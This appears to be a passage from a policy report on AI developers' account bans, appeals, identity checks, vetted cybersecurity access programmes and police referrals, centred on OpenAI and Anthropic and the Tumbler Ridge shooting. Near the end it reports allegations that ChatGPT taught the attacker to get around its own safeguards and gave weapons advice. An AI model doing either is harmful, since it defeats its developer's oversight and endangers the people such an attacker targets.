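|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% | 0.37% |

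Anthropic's bans rose almost eightfold from the second half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, and its reversals of bans rose about twenty-fivefold. Anthropic doesn't explain the rise in bans or break down the total by offence, so outsiders can't tell how much of the rise comes from networks of fake accounts, users in unsupported countries or people who asked for something dangerous.

A change in what the company counts may have contributed. In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) mentioned only violations of its usage policy. By January 2026, Anthropic (2026) had added breaches of its consumer and commercial terms and its rules on supported regions. But the broader wording already accompanied the figure of 1.45 million, so it can't by itself explain the later jump.

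The share of appeals that succeed is different from the share of bans that were wrong. Suppose a company bans 1,000,000 accounts, receives 50,000 appeals and reverses 2,000 bans. Then 4% of appeals succeed and 0.2% of bans are reversed. Neither figure is the error rate, because 950,000 bans were never appealed and the reviewers may have misjudged some of the appeals they received.

If every reversal corrects a real mistake, then:

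wrongful bans = reversals / (share of wrongly banned users who appeal × share of those appeals that succeed)

The published counts are equally consistent with 0.5% or 10% of bans being wrongful. The 2,000 reversals imply 5,000 wrongful bans if half of the wrongly banned users appeal and reviewers grant 80% of those appeals, but 100,000 if only 5% appeal and reviewers grant 40%.

For Anthropic, 0.37% is therefore closer to a minimum for the share of wrongful bans than to an estimate of it, and even that assumes the company reinstated no one out of leniency. Some appeals and reversals will also concern bans from an earlier period. The change over time is more informative. The number of appeals per ban hardly changed between the last two periods, while the share of appeals that succeeded tripled. If reviewers did not become more generous and wrongly banned people were no more likely to appeal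 than before, the share of wrongful bans also roughly tripled.

A company could estimate the share of its bans that are wrong by drawing a random sample, including bans nobody appealed, and having reviewers judge the evidence without knowing the original decision. If 20 of 1,000 sampled bans turned out to be wrong, the true rate would probably lie between about 1% and 3%. The UK government suggests the same kind of check for blocked requests. Reviewers would still miss innocent people whose conversations look like misuse, such as a security tester whose contract isn't in the chat.

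OpenAI posted figures alongside its DSA report for 2024, but they cover only users in EU member states. Comparing companies on such figures is also risky, because a company that closes thousands of fake accounts one hour after they open will report far more bans, and probably fewer appeals per ban, than one that mostly bans long-standing customers.

### Confirmed mistakes

On 5 June 2026 OpenAI suspended accounts by mistake. In its status log, as copied in Pingoru's *OpenAI incident* (2026), the company attributed the suspensions to "an issue" that it did not explain. According to Pulsetic's *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026), another copy of the log, the incident lasted 2 hours and 42 minutes, and OpenAI restored the accounts and emailed the users. OpenAI did not say how many people it had suspended.

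Some users complained that the repair had not restored their accounts. In *Account Deactivated*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one asked why the company was rejecting appeals when a bug had caused the closures. The support account confirmed that a known issue had "incorrectly deactivated" some accounts and told those still locked out to open a support ticket. In another thread, *Banned for no reason, terrible support*, it acknowledged the frustration of a user whose appeal OpenAI might have processed before the broader fix. Some people may have remained banned because they appealed too early and reviewers who didn't know about the fault upheld the decision. A company that discovers such a fault should reopen all the appeals it rejected while the fault went unnoticed.

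Security work can also lead to mistaken bans. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026) reports that OpenAI banned a security researcher for "Cyber Abuse" because of reverse engineering (taking software apart to learn how it works). After 11 days, OpenAI apologised, restored the account and told the researcher that it had never prohibited reverse engineering. The report is second-hand, but the error is plausible.

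Other users describe similar errors that OpenAI hasn't confirmed. In *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*, a recruiter claims to have lost an account after pasting in security specialists' résumés that mentioned exploit development and penetration testing. In *Banned for "Child Sexual Exploitation" (False Positive)*, another user suspects that instructions telling a moderation bot to look for abusive content led to the ban. Both explanations are plausible, but a guilty user might write the same thing, and outsiders cannot see the conversations.

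OpenAI's new usage policies prohibit "unsolicited safety testing" as well as circumventing safeguards, which may add to the risk for researchers. A researcher who finds a jailbreak through uninvited testing and reports it promptly has still broken the rules. OpenAI may choose not to punish such researchers, but a written exemption would protect them better.

### The closures of 7 and 8 November 2026

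On 7 November, complaints about sudden account closures appeared on Reddit and OpenAI's developer forum. A subscriber to the $200-a-month ChatGPT Pro plan reported an "account_deactivated" error with no warning or email. The user claimed to be in one of OpenAI's cybersecurity access programmes and suspected that connecting through VPN servers in different regions had caused the closure. Another Pro subscriber said OpenAI had linked their account to one it had closed earlier. This user denied having any other account, and OpenAI rejected their appeal about an hour after they filed it. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported both cases in *曝 ChatGPT 突现封号风波，200 美元 Pro 用户也遭殃*.

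Complaints continued the next day, when a customer who claimed to have paid for ChatGPT for about four years said OpenAI had rejected one appeal within a few minutes and another in about one minute, according to the Russian-language report *Пользователи ChatGPT жалуются на внезапные блокировки аккаунтов без предупреждения* (2026).

OpenAI confirmed almost none of this. Its support account replied on the forum that it couldn't handle individual appeals in public, and directed users to the link in their notification email or to the appeal form. It did not explain the closures or say how many there were. *Власники платних підписок ChatGPT втрачають доступ до акаунтів* (2026), from the Ukrainian financial site Мінфін, stressed that there was no confirmation of a mass campaign, a connection between the cases or VPN use as a common cause. IT之家 was similarly cautious.

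Other outlets made stronger claims. 机器之心 called the closures large-scale and said that, according to users, the worst affected accounts were those that resold API credit, shared seats on a team plan, converted Codex access into an unofficial API, or bought subscriptions in countries where they cost less. 新浪网 wrote that software had picked out the accounts in bulk without individual review, but cited only users' reports as evidence.

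A campaign against resellers would fit the timing. According to 机器之心, OpenAI began limiting how many paid accounts could share a device or payment card around 2 November, and its rule on resellers was due to take effect on 20 November. A campaign could also explain the complaints from people who insist they did nothing wrong, because a shared card or network can link innocent users to a reseller's accounts. But this is an inference, and people complain about bans on these forums all the time. Once a few posts attract attention, others with older or unrelated bans may join in. Only OpenAI's daily totals of account closures could show whether it closed unusually many that weekend.

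### Losing stored work

Losing the data stored in an account can harm a banned user more than losing the service. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Users Report Closures of Free API, Shared Team and Pro Accounts* (2026) relays a developer's unverified claim to have lost years of chats and the personal memories that ChatGPT had stored. Others mentioned diaries, notes and half-finished projects for clients. A new user can switch to a competitor, but someone with a working archive can't move it after the account has closed.

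Anthropic lets banned users log in to export their data or delete their account, although it may limit the export depending on the violation. That limit makes sense, because giving a criminal a copy of malware written with Claude would defeat the purpose of the ban. OpenAI's help page on account closures explains how to appeal but describes no comparable export. EU data protection law gives people a right to a copy of their personal data, even after a ban, but a formal request can take a month or longer.

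Letting banned users export their work reduces the harm of a wrongful ban with little loss of safety. This lowers *C* in the rule above, so a developer that allows exports can justify banning users on somewhat weaker evidence.

### Secrecy, notice and appeal

Companies have a good reason to say little about why they closed an account. If OpenAI had told the ScopeCreep malware developer that it recognised his accounts by their temporary email addresses, he could have switched to ordinary ones. Explaining how investigators link accounts would help the distillation networks even more, because they open thousands of accounts and could learn from each closure which signals to avoid.

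But the banned user is often the person best able to correct a mistake, and can't do so without knowing the accusation. The recruiter could answer a charge of "Cyber Abuse" by pointing to the résumés, but the Pro subscriber accused of a link to a closed account had no specific claim to rebut, because OpenAI apparently did not identify the other account. Vague notices also make appeals harder to judge, since honest users guess what they did and fill the form with irrelevant detail.

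The company can usually name the rule it believes the user broke, the approximate date and the kind of content without revealing which classifier or account signal led to the decision. Even these details give offenders some guidance, so the company may be justified in withholding them while an investigation continues, but it is hard to justify never explaining the decision to someone who has lost years of work.

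A fair appeal also needs a reviewer who can change the result. OpenAI stated in its report for 2024 that a human agent reviews appeals against terminated accounts. A human may still have handled an appeal that was rejected within a minute, but couldn't have read much of a long conversation in that time. The recruiter also quotes OpenAI's refusal to consider "additional requests to appeal this case". A user who gets only one appeal and doesn't know the reason for the ban may waste it by appealing in a hurry.

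Where the DSA applies, Article 17 requires a hosting service (one that stores information at its users' request) to give a user a clear and specific statement of reasons when it suspends or closes their account over illegal content or content that breaks its terms. The statement must cover the facts relied on, the legal or contractual ground, any use of automated means in the decision and the ways to challenge it. The service doesn't have to explain in detail how its detection works.

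Article 20 also lets users complain free of charge for at least six months after the decision. Qualified staff must supervise how the company decides complaints, and the company may not decide them solely by automated means. Under Article 21, users can also take the dispute to a certified outside body, whose decision is not binding. Automatic rejections of the kind users alleged in November would break Article 20 if the article covered their accounts.

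The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) may not cover most bans of chatbot users. Articles 20 and 21 apply to online platforms, which spread users' content to the public, unlike a private conversation with a chatbot. Shared chats and public galleries of custom chatbots come closer. OpenAI included ChatGPT account terminations in its DSA report, while Anthropic reports only on certain features of Claude.ai that it considers within the law's scope. Article 17 applies more broadly, to hosting services in general, but it concerns the content a user provides, so a ban for sharing a password or living in an unsupported country seems to fall outside it.

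## Checking who users are and vetting them for wider access

A ban closes an account, but the person behind it can open another, as the networks distilling Claude did within hours. Suppose a new account costs *c* to open, earns its owner *v* a day and survives *d* days before the developer closes it. Coming back pays as long as:

*v* × *d* > *c*

The developer can shorten *d* by detecting misuse sooner, or raise *c* by making accounts harder to open. A higher *c* hurts honest users less than offenders, because honest users usually pay it only once. Suppose a check adds $5 to the cost of an account. An operator who wants 20,000 accounts pays an extra $100,000, and pays again after every round of bans. But $5 would not deter someone who needs only one account for a serious attack. To stop that person, the developer has to find out who is signing up.

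### Phones, cards and devices

OpenAI blocks internet-based (VoIP) numbers in its phone checks. Such numbers are easy to get in bulk, but offenders can also rent real mobile numbers for the few minutes needed to receive a code. An honest person without a mobile phone may fail the check. OpenAI also limits each account to one person, partly because sharing a login increases the risk of misuse.

The Ukrainian news agency RBC-Ukraine reports that OpenAI's November 2026 limits on how many paid accounts can share a device or payment card apply to the Go, Plus and Pro plans but not to free or corporate accounts. If too many paid accounts are linked to one card or device, the system blocks new purchases or makes the user log out. Logging out or cancelling a subscription does not necessarily lift the restriction, and relatives who share a computer or card have to contact support if they are restricted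 by mistake.

According to the German IT firm ctsd's *ChatGPT-Gerätelimits* (2026), OpenAI has not published the thresholds for ChatGPT's device limit. The firm says OpenAI recognises devices by their technical "fingerprint", so switching browsers or using a VPN does not easily get around the limit. It says the limit is meant to stop customers from running several $20 subscriptions instead of buying a more expensive plan.

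That aim is mainly commercial. As a safety measure, the limit has an obvious gap, because a banned user can return on a free account. It should work better against resellers, who need many paid accounts, though a large operation can spread those accounts across many payment cards and rented machines.

### Documents, companies and countries

An identity document is a stronger check, because few people can cheaply get a second passport. Individuals who apply to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which gives security professionals wider access, need a physical photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Document checks also burden honest users more, because they have to link their legal name to their conversations, and people without valid papers cannot pass. The UK government's proposal to check identity only where the risk is higher would spare most users this burden.

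Anthropic asks organisations for their legal name, address and business registration number. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* says that the verification company Persona carries out a "Know Your Business" check, and OpenAI then reviews the organisation's eligibility and suitability itself. In many countries anyone can register a company within days, so a registration number alone proves little. To use Anthropic's model for penetration testing, a small firm without recognised accreditation or similar proof must have been registered for at least a year. It also needs two certified testers and evidence of recent work.

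Anthropic excludes users in unsupported countries and certain entities owned or controlled from those countries. Otherwise, a company in an excluded country could buy access through a foreign subsidiary. Ownership is harder to check than location, because an IP address gives at least a rough location, while ownership records may be secret or out of date. Neither IP addresses nor ownership records show a user's nationality. The US government's order of June 2026 depended on nationality, which Anthropic could not verify.

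Regional exclusion also shuts out students and programmers who only want help with ordinary work. Some of them will connect through a VPN, which makes them look like people evading a ban. Others will buy access from a reseller, so the exclusion probably enlarges the grey market in which organised offenders hide.

### Resellers and model routers

A model router, or AI gateway, forwards its customers' requests to models from several developers, normally under its own account with each. Customers get a single bill, can compare models and can keep working when one developer has an outage. But each developer sees only one business customer with very mixed traffic. A user it has banned can return through the router, and the developer is unlikely to notice unless the router attaches user identifiers to requests.

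Other resellers have no agreement with the developer. They open large numbers of accounts and use these accounts to pass on their customers' requests. Closing one of these accounts may cut off dozens of people, most of whom have never asked for anything harmful.

Infobae (2026), an Argentine news site, reports that the approval rule OpenAI introduced on 20 November 2026 covers routers and gateways. Apps that only build a model into their own features are exempt, but they may be hard to distinguish from routers and gateways. For example, a writing tool with a chat box that forwards whatever the user types gives almost the same access as a router.

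The policy's effect on misuse depends on its conditions for approval, which it does not list. If OpenAI requires routers to check their customers and attach a stable identifier to each request, it can recognise a returning offender more easily. If it only keeps a list of approved routers, it will know which router to contact about misuse but still won't be able to identify the user responsible.

### No published figures on returning users

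Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published how many banned users come back, or whether any of these checks reduces the number. Anthropic's half-yearly figures count accounts, so one person who loses fifty accounts adds fifty to the total. Infobae reports that OpenAI tightened its sign-up controls and extended its monitoring to linked networks after the large account clusters of July 2026, but OpenAI did not publish a before-and-after comparison.

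A company could test a new check by applying it to a random half of sign-ups and comparing the amount of misuse in the two halves. Counting the accounts it can link to banned users would be less reliable, because a check that led offenders to disguise themselves better would lower the count and look like a success. Comparing misuse could still overstate how well the check would work if everyone faced it, because offenders who failed it could keep signing up until they landed in the unchecked half.

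### Lighter safeguards for approved users

Developers also use identity checks to give approved users more capable models or lighter safeguards. AISI classes this arrangement, known as vetted access, as an "access safeguard". Vetted access helps where a classifier can't distinguish a security tester's request from a criminal's.

Vetting that reduces the share of harmful conversations also increases the share of alarms that are false. In the earlier example, 1 conversation in 100,000 was harmful and slightly fewer than 1 in 100 alarms were correct. If vetting cut the share of harmful conversations to 1 in 1,000,000, only about 1 alarm in 1,000 would be correct. Blocking approved users would therefore interrupt far more honest work for each attack it stopped. However, an attacker who gets through the vetting faces weaker safeguards than everyone else.

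Anthropic started Project Glasswing in April 2026 because it feared that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could make large AI-driven cyberattacks more likely. It gave the model to companies including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase for defensive work, and to roughly 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic also committed up to $100 million in usage credits. According to *Project Glasswing*, an unofficial summary of the model's system card, classifiers monitored these partners' requests for misuse but did not block them.

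In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries to the programme, including some in power, water and healthcare. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that for most partners, a major attack on their software could affect more than 100 million people. Anthropic was thus choosing whom to protect first, and a competent security researcher who had no such software had no obvious place in the programme.

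OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber was open to individuals. It began in February 2026 with automated identity checks, and OpenAI later added tiers for people willing to prove they were defenders, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. The programme is now called Daybreak and has two tiers, Blue for defensive work and Red for authorised attacks.

In October, Anthropic reorganised its Cyber Verification Program into three tiers. Defense Access covers work such as malware analysis, Red Team Access covers penetration testing and exploit development, and Specialized Access covers authorised attacks on systems such as power grids. Glasswing members move to Specialized Access for newer models.

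| | Project Glasswing | Cyber Verification Program (Anthropic) | Daybreak (OpenAI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who qualifies | Organisations whose software could cause great damage if attacked | Individuals and organisations for Defense; organisations only for the higher tiers | Individuals and organisations for Blue; organisations only for Red |
| What the developer checks | The organisation's security | Identity or business registration, purpose and security controls; proof of experience for Red Team; authority to test critical systems for Specialized | Identity, paid plan and hardware key for individuals; business check and internal review for organisations |
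| What users get | Claude Mythos Preview, with monitoring but no blocking | Lighter safeguards on newer Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models, depending on the tier | Blue: fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol and some other models; Red: also on Astra, plus specialised cyber models |
| How access ends | Existing terms continue for older models | Anthropic may narrow or withdraw it over policy violations, at its sole discretion | Individuals lose it if their plan or account security no longer qualifies; OpenAI can also end it on policy grounds |

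The companies differ most in what they offer individuals. Anthropic includes its Mythos models in every tier, so an approved freelancer can use one with somewhat lighter safeguards. OpenAI keeps the standard safeguards on Astra for Blue users and reserves the lighter ones for organisations with Red approval. Its most specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, requires another approval.

Both programmes are mainly for work on an organisation's own systems, so outside testers face extra restrictions. Under Anthropic's rules, a firm hired to run test attacks on a hospital's network needs separate approval for client work, and the hospital may receive only finished results that the firm's staff have reviewed. OpenAI allows users to test systems they have explicit permission to test, but its onboarding guide excludes "externally offered security services" and refers firms that provide them to a partner programme.

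Neither company can easily confirm that the hospital agreed to a particular test. Anthropic asks in-house teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, but it relies on the applicant's word for this, so monitoring has to continue after approval. Anthropic requires data retention from everyone in the programme, except organisations that already have an exemption for its Fable or Mythos models. It also prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data in every tier.

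### Losing approval

Vetted access also gives a developer a milder sanction than a ban. At OpenAI, a researcher who loses access to Daybreak keeps their ChatGPT account and chats, and can keep working under the standard safeguards. In principle, a developer can therefore withdraw wider access on weaker evidence than it would need to close an account.

People can still lose approval through no fault of their own. In *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account* (2026), a thread on OpenAI's forum, an approved user reported losing access on 19 August and seeing a message that their identity "couldn't be verified" or the account was ineligible. OpenAI has acknowledged that it corrected a technical fault in its verification process and then removed access from the affected Blue accounts. It apologised and invited these users to reapply under the current requirements, but did not guarantee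 approval. The forum case may have had the same cause, but OpenAI has not confirmed this.

OpenAI may let a rejected applicant try verification again, but its support staff can't override the result or explain the checks behind it. Anthropic lets organisations and individuals reapply after seven days, ideally with better evidence, but reapplying is of limited use to someone who doesn't know what was wrong with the first application.

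### Privacy, exclusion and borrowed identities

Honest users give up a lot of privacy to be vetted. A freelancer in Anthropic's programme must provide an identity document and let the company retain the text of their work, while a large customer with a retention exemption can keep its text private. Defenders of the arrangement can reply that applying is voluntary, and that relaxing safeguards without identity checks would give criminals the same access. This argument is more convincing for exploit development than for malware analysis. Anthropic classes malware analysis as benign, but its classifiers may interrupt it, so a researcher may have to prove their identity to do work the company never meant to prohibit.

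Independent researchers can get access, at least to the lower tiers. The security newsletter AppSec Santa (2026) describes one whom Claude blocked in the morning and Anthropic approved about three hours later. The newsletter infers that applicants need a public record, such as published research, talks or credit for discovering flaws. If so, the system works well for established researchers and badly for beginners, who need access to build such a record. Both companies also close their offensive tiers to individuals. One argument for this is that an organisation has more to lose from abuse and can supervise its staff, but the rule excludes the many skilled bug hunters who work alone.

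Applicants in poorer countries face additional barriers. Security certificates, accreditations and paid bug-bounty programmes cost money, and Daybreak isn't available in every region. Under the October version of its *Cyber Verification Program*, Anthropic may also refuse an applicant because of the applicant's legal environment or the risk that someone could divert the model's abilities or compel access to them. For Specialized Access, Anthropic and the US government review every organisation together, so a foreign electricity company's chance to test its defences may depend partly on the US government.

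People without access can still benefit when others fix the software they use. By June, the first Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and a fix to a widely used operating system protects any clinic that installs it, in Malawi as well as in Boston. But partners are unlikely to examine software that only one country's hospitals or tax offices use. Anthropic accepts that the programme was far too small, and estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools.

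Approved accounts are also attractive to thieves. Individual Daybreak users must therefore have a physical security key whose login credential cannot be copied to another device, so a stolen password is not enough to log in. Organisations in Anthropic's programme have had to replace their API keys at least every seven days, which limits how long a stolen key works. From 15 December 2026, Defense Access no longer permits long-lived keys.

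These measures don't stop an approved user from renting out access. Anthropic reduces the number of people who could do so by capping Red Team Access at 75 users per organisation and Specialized Access at 25, and by requiring background checks for both. If a freelancer lent out a laptop and security key, the borrower would still pass every login check, and the developer would have to notice from the requests that someone else was using the account.

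## Telling the police, governments and other companies

Someone whose account has been closed can still carry out a plan, so after a ban the developer has to decide whether to tell anyone outside the company. The law settles this for some offences, above all the sexual abuse of children. When a user may be planning violence, North American companies have mostly decided for themselves. In June 2025, for example, OpenAI decided not to report a user who later killed eight people.

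### Legal duties and voluntary referrals

US law requires online services to report apparent CSAM once they know about it, but does not require them to search for it. The reports go to the CyberTipline of the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a non-profit organisation that reviews them and passes them to the police. OpenAI says its reports may include the material itself and information about the user and the victim. It may send several reports about the same user or file, so the total is not a count of offenders.

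Authorities can also ask the developer for user data. They can compel it to hand over account details with a subpoena, but they generally need a warrant for the text of conversations. In an emergency, officials may ask without either, and the company may refuse. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 62 of 75 requests for content, but only one of 10 emergency requests.

Referrals about possible violence, by contrast, are usually voluntary in the US. The table combines figures from OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* with the number of referrals the company announced in October 2026.

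| Route | Who starts it | Must OpenAI act? | Published count |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberTipline report | OpenAI | Yes, once it knows of the material | 126,597 (January–June 2026) |
| Request for account data | An authority | Yes, if the order is valid | 620 (January–June 2026) |
| Request for content | An authority | Yes, if the order is valid | 146 (January–June 2026) |
| Emergency request | An authority | No | 28 (January–June 2026) |
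| Referral | OpenAI | Usually not | Over 200 (July–September 2026) |

OpenAI sends roughly 300 times as many CyberTipline reports as referrals each quarter. A reviewer can usually recognise an abuse image, but a referral about violence depends on predicting what someone will do.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated monitoring flagged the ChatGPT account of a teenager from Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The user had described gun violence over several days, according to Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*, which relays a Wall Street Journal investigation. About a dozen employees debated what to do. Some saw the messages as a sign of real violence and urged the company's leaders to warn the authorities, but the leaders declined, according to UNN's *New details emerge in the Tumbler Ridge mass murder case*, which cites the same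 newspaper.

OpenAI banned the account that month. According to CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026), the company referred users to the police only if their activity indicated "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", and it judged that this account did not meet that threshold.

On 10 February 2026 the user, by then 18, killed eight people at a family home and a secondary school, then died by suicide. ARY News' *OpenAI banned Canada shooting suspect months before attack* (2026) reports that OpenAI then contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), which confirmed the contact to the Associated Press. OpenAI discovered the attacker's second ChatGPT account only after the police released the attacker's name, according to Castanet's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT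 account*.

The ban therefore achieved little. It may even have left the company knowing less about a person it considered worrying, because it closed the account staff had been reading and they did not know about the person's other account. This makes it hard to defend banning a potentially violent user without telling anyone, unless the company is confident that the danger is small.

Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI to Ottawa on 24 February. They expressed "disappointment" that the company had brought no "substantial new safety measures", according to CFJC Today's *Federal officials express ‘disappointment’ after OpenAI meeting over B.C. shooting* (2026). Two days later, OpenAI's vice-president for global policy, O’Leary (2026), wrote to the AI minister, Evan Solomon. She promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and regular reviews of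 the thresholds in OpenAI's automated systems. She also wrote that the company had made its referral criteria more flexible and that, if it discovered the account today, it would report it.

O'Leary said the work on the criteria took place "several months ago". If OpenAI changed them before the attack, applying them to accounts it had already banned might have led it to report this user in time. Global News asked exactly when the changes took effect and got no answer. In March, Solomon asked OpenAI to reassess every message it had flagged in the past year (Osman, 2026, *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*). A company that lowers its reporting threshold should reassess past cases without being asked, since some of the people it decided not to report may still be dangerous.

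Nobody can know whether a referral would have prevented the shooting. Eight months before the attack, the police would have had to identify the user, recognise the danger and find legal grounds to act. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote to the community that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not reported the account, according to OraCore's *Why OpenAI Must Stop Treating Violent Threats as a Threshold Test*. Victims' families have filed seven lawsuits, and British Columbia sued the company in September 2026.

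The same month, the journalist Mark Follman published parts of the attacker's chats. *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) reports that the chatbot had taught the attacker how to get around its own safeguards. Follman also alleges that ChatGPT joined in violent fantasies and gave practical advice about weapons in the months before the attack, according to *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (Joveski, 2026). If these accounts are accurate, the model's training to refuse such requests failed too. Any chats from after the ban must have taken place on an account that OpenAI had not linked to the banned user.

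### How OpenAI's threshold changed

The wording of OpenAI's threshold for referring users to the police has hardly changed. Its earlier policy allowed referrals for "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others", according to TechNadu's *ChatGPT Conversations May Be Reviewed and Sent to Police If Deemed ‘Dangerous’*. The procedure OpenAI published in April 2026 still requires an "imminent and credible risk", but reviewers can now find such a risk even if the user hasn't mentioned a target, a means and a time. Mental health and behavioural experts help them with difficult cases.

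Referrals have risen sharply. OpenAI typically made about 15 to 30 a year, according to the Journal's sources, but made more than 200 in the third quarter of 2026. At that pace it would make 800 a year, roughly 27 to 53 times the earlier rate. Growth in the number of users may explain part of the rise, and the two figures may not cover the same kinds of referral.

OpenAI claims its referrals are "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots". Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company does not say how many led to arrests, which countries they concerned or how many involved a threat to a particular person. One of OpenAI's two examples is a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which alerted Brazil's justice ministry. A court case may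 yet establish what he intended. His lawyer denies his guilt and objects that OpenAI handed over only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies. Those replies could matter because a threat may read differently if the chatbot had suggested a role-play.

The Brazilian example also falls outside the quarter it is meant to illustrate. The man left custody on 13 August after being held for 54 days, so the police must have detained him around 20 June, and OpenAI must have reported him before then.

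OpenAI's staff disagreed about the old threshold. When they reviewed about ten cases at a meeting in the summer of 2025, investigators wanted to notify the police far more often, while the legal team argued for more privacy. OpenAI had reported a student in Tennessee who seemed to be planning a school shooting. It did not report a teenager in Texas who role-played shooting classmates and uploaded a map of his school and pictures of himself with a gun. The map and the gun pointed to a target and a means, the kind of evidence a strict threshold is supposed to require, so the decision may have been wrong even though employees knew of no violence by him since.

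### Anthropic's reports to the police

Anthropic also reports users. On 26 September 2026, a woman in Florida wrote to Claude that she would "shoot up" the local sheriff's office, and the next day she allegedly mentioned a new gun. Anthropic's systems flagged the conversation, a reviewer judged the threat credible and the company told the police, who arrested her. She described the chat as a diary. Court records show a felony charge dated 30 September, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic reports Florida woman’s Claude ‘diary’ threat to shoot up sheriff’s office*.

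The Florida law covers written threats sent "in any manner in which it may be viewed by another person". The woman's lawyer could argue that she was writing to a machine, but prosecutors could reply that Anthropic tells users its staff may read flagged chats. If a court accepts that reply, the developer's monitoring helps turn private writing into a criminal threat, and people who use a chatbot as a diary should know this.

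Anthropic's reports do not always lead to an arrest. In August, a user in San Francisco threatened Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and claimed to have bought a rifle. Anthropic notified the police, who did not arrest the user. On 24 November, a man in South Korea threatened to bomb the company's headquarters. Anthropic alerted the FBI, which contacted the Korean police. They traced the man's internet connection and searched his flat on 2 December. They found no explosives and concluded there was no danger, but were still considering charges, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Shares Claude User’s Messages and Data With FBI* (2026). The man told them he had been swearing at the chatbot as a joke.

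The police took eight days to reach him, even though Anthropic reportedly contacted the FBI at once. That would have been far too slow to stop a real bomber, and it supports OpenAI's promise to deal with the Canadian police directly. In this case and the San Francisco one, Anthropic was judging a threat against itself or its chief executive. An outside reviewer would be useful in such cases, as long as consulting one did not delay an urgent warning.

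Anthropic's privacy policy lets it disclose data when it believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm to people or property. This threshold is broader than OpenAI's because it includes property and does not require the harm to be imminent. The policy permits Anthropic to report someone but does not commit it to doing so. Anthropic does not count the referrals it makes on its own initiative in its report on government requests.

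### Where to set the threshold

If a company lowers its threshold for referring users to the police, it will report more attackers but also many more people who would never have hurt anyone. Suppose 100,000 users a year write something violent enough for a person to review, and 20 of them will attack someone. With a high threshold, the company refers 200 people, including 8 of the 20. With a low threshold, it refers 10,000, including 16. By using the low threshold, the company reports eight more attackers and almost 9,800 more harmless people, or about 1,200 for each additional attacker.

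Some of those people are writing thrillers, and others are venting about a boss. Some want help with unwanted violent thoughts that frighten them, a common symptom of obsessive-compulsive disorder. OpenAI argues that an unannounced police visit can be distressing, particularly for a young person and their family. The harm depends on how the police respond, which the developer can't control. A phone call from a trained officer may do little damage, but armed officers at the door can put a harmless person's life at risk.

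The company's critics reply that a few hours of distress matter little compared with eight deaths. This is a strong argument for reporting someone like the Texan teenager, but it doesn't justify reporting everyone who writes about violence. If users learn that sharing dark thoughts brings the police, the people who most need help may stop sharing them. The developer then loses both the warning and the chance to direct those people to a crisis line.

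Clinicians have faced a similar choice for decades. In *Tarasoff* (1976), California's Supreme Court held that a therapist whose patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone must take reasonable steps to protect that person. But a therapist knows the patient and can ask what a remark meant, while a reviewer at OpenAI has only the text, although there may be months of it. Clinicians can help a company interpret that text, but their rule would be hard to apply to hundreds of millions of strangers.

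The scale is even greater for suicide. About 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or 150,000 in every 100 million, show signs of suicidal planning or intent, according to ConsumerAffairs' *OpenAI adds new safeguards to ChatGPT amid rising mental-health concerns*. Under its earlier policy, OpenAI did not refer self-harm cases to the police and offered these users support instead. OpenAI's *Building towards age prediction* (2025) announced an exception for minors, under which the company may involve the police in rare cases of acute distress.

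Referrals give police useful leads, but police still have to trace and visit people. The sheriff in the Florida case, Carmine Marceno, warned users that what they share with an AI is "never truly anonymous". Sharon Polsky, who heads the Privacy and Access Council of Canada, questioned how far private companies "should be compelled to work on behalf of the state", in BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*. If the US government makes a company search private messages, judges may treat the company as a government agent and exclude the evidence because nobody obtained a warrant.

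Canada and OpenAI have reportedly discussed letting Canadian experts assess flagged chats before anyone calls the police. Another idea is to restrict access to chatbots. CIPPIC, a technology-law clinic at the University of Ottawa, objects that this would not settle what companies must do when they detect alarming behaviour. A good reporting law would have to settle that without copying China's requirement that companies report users for any illegal activity.

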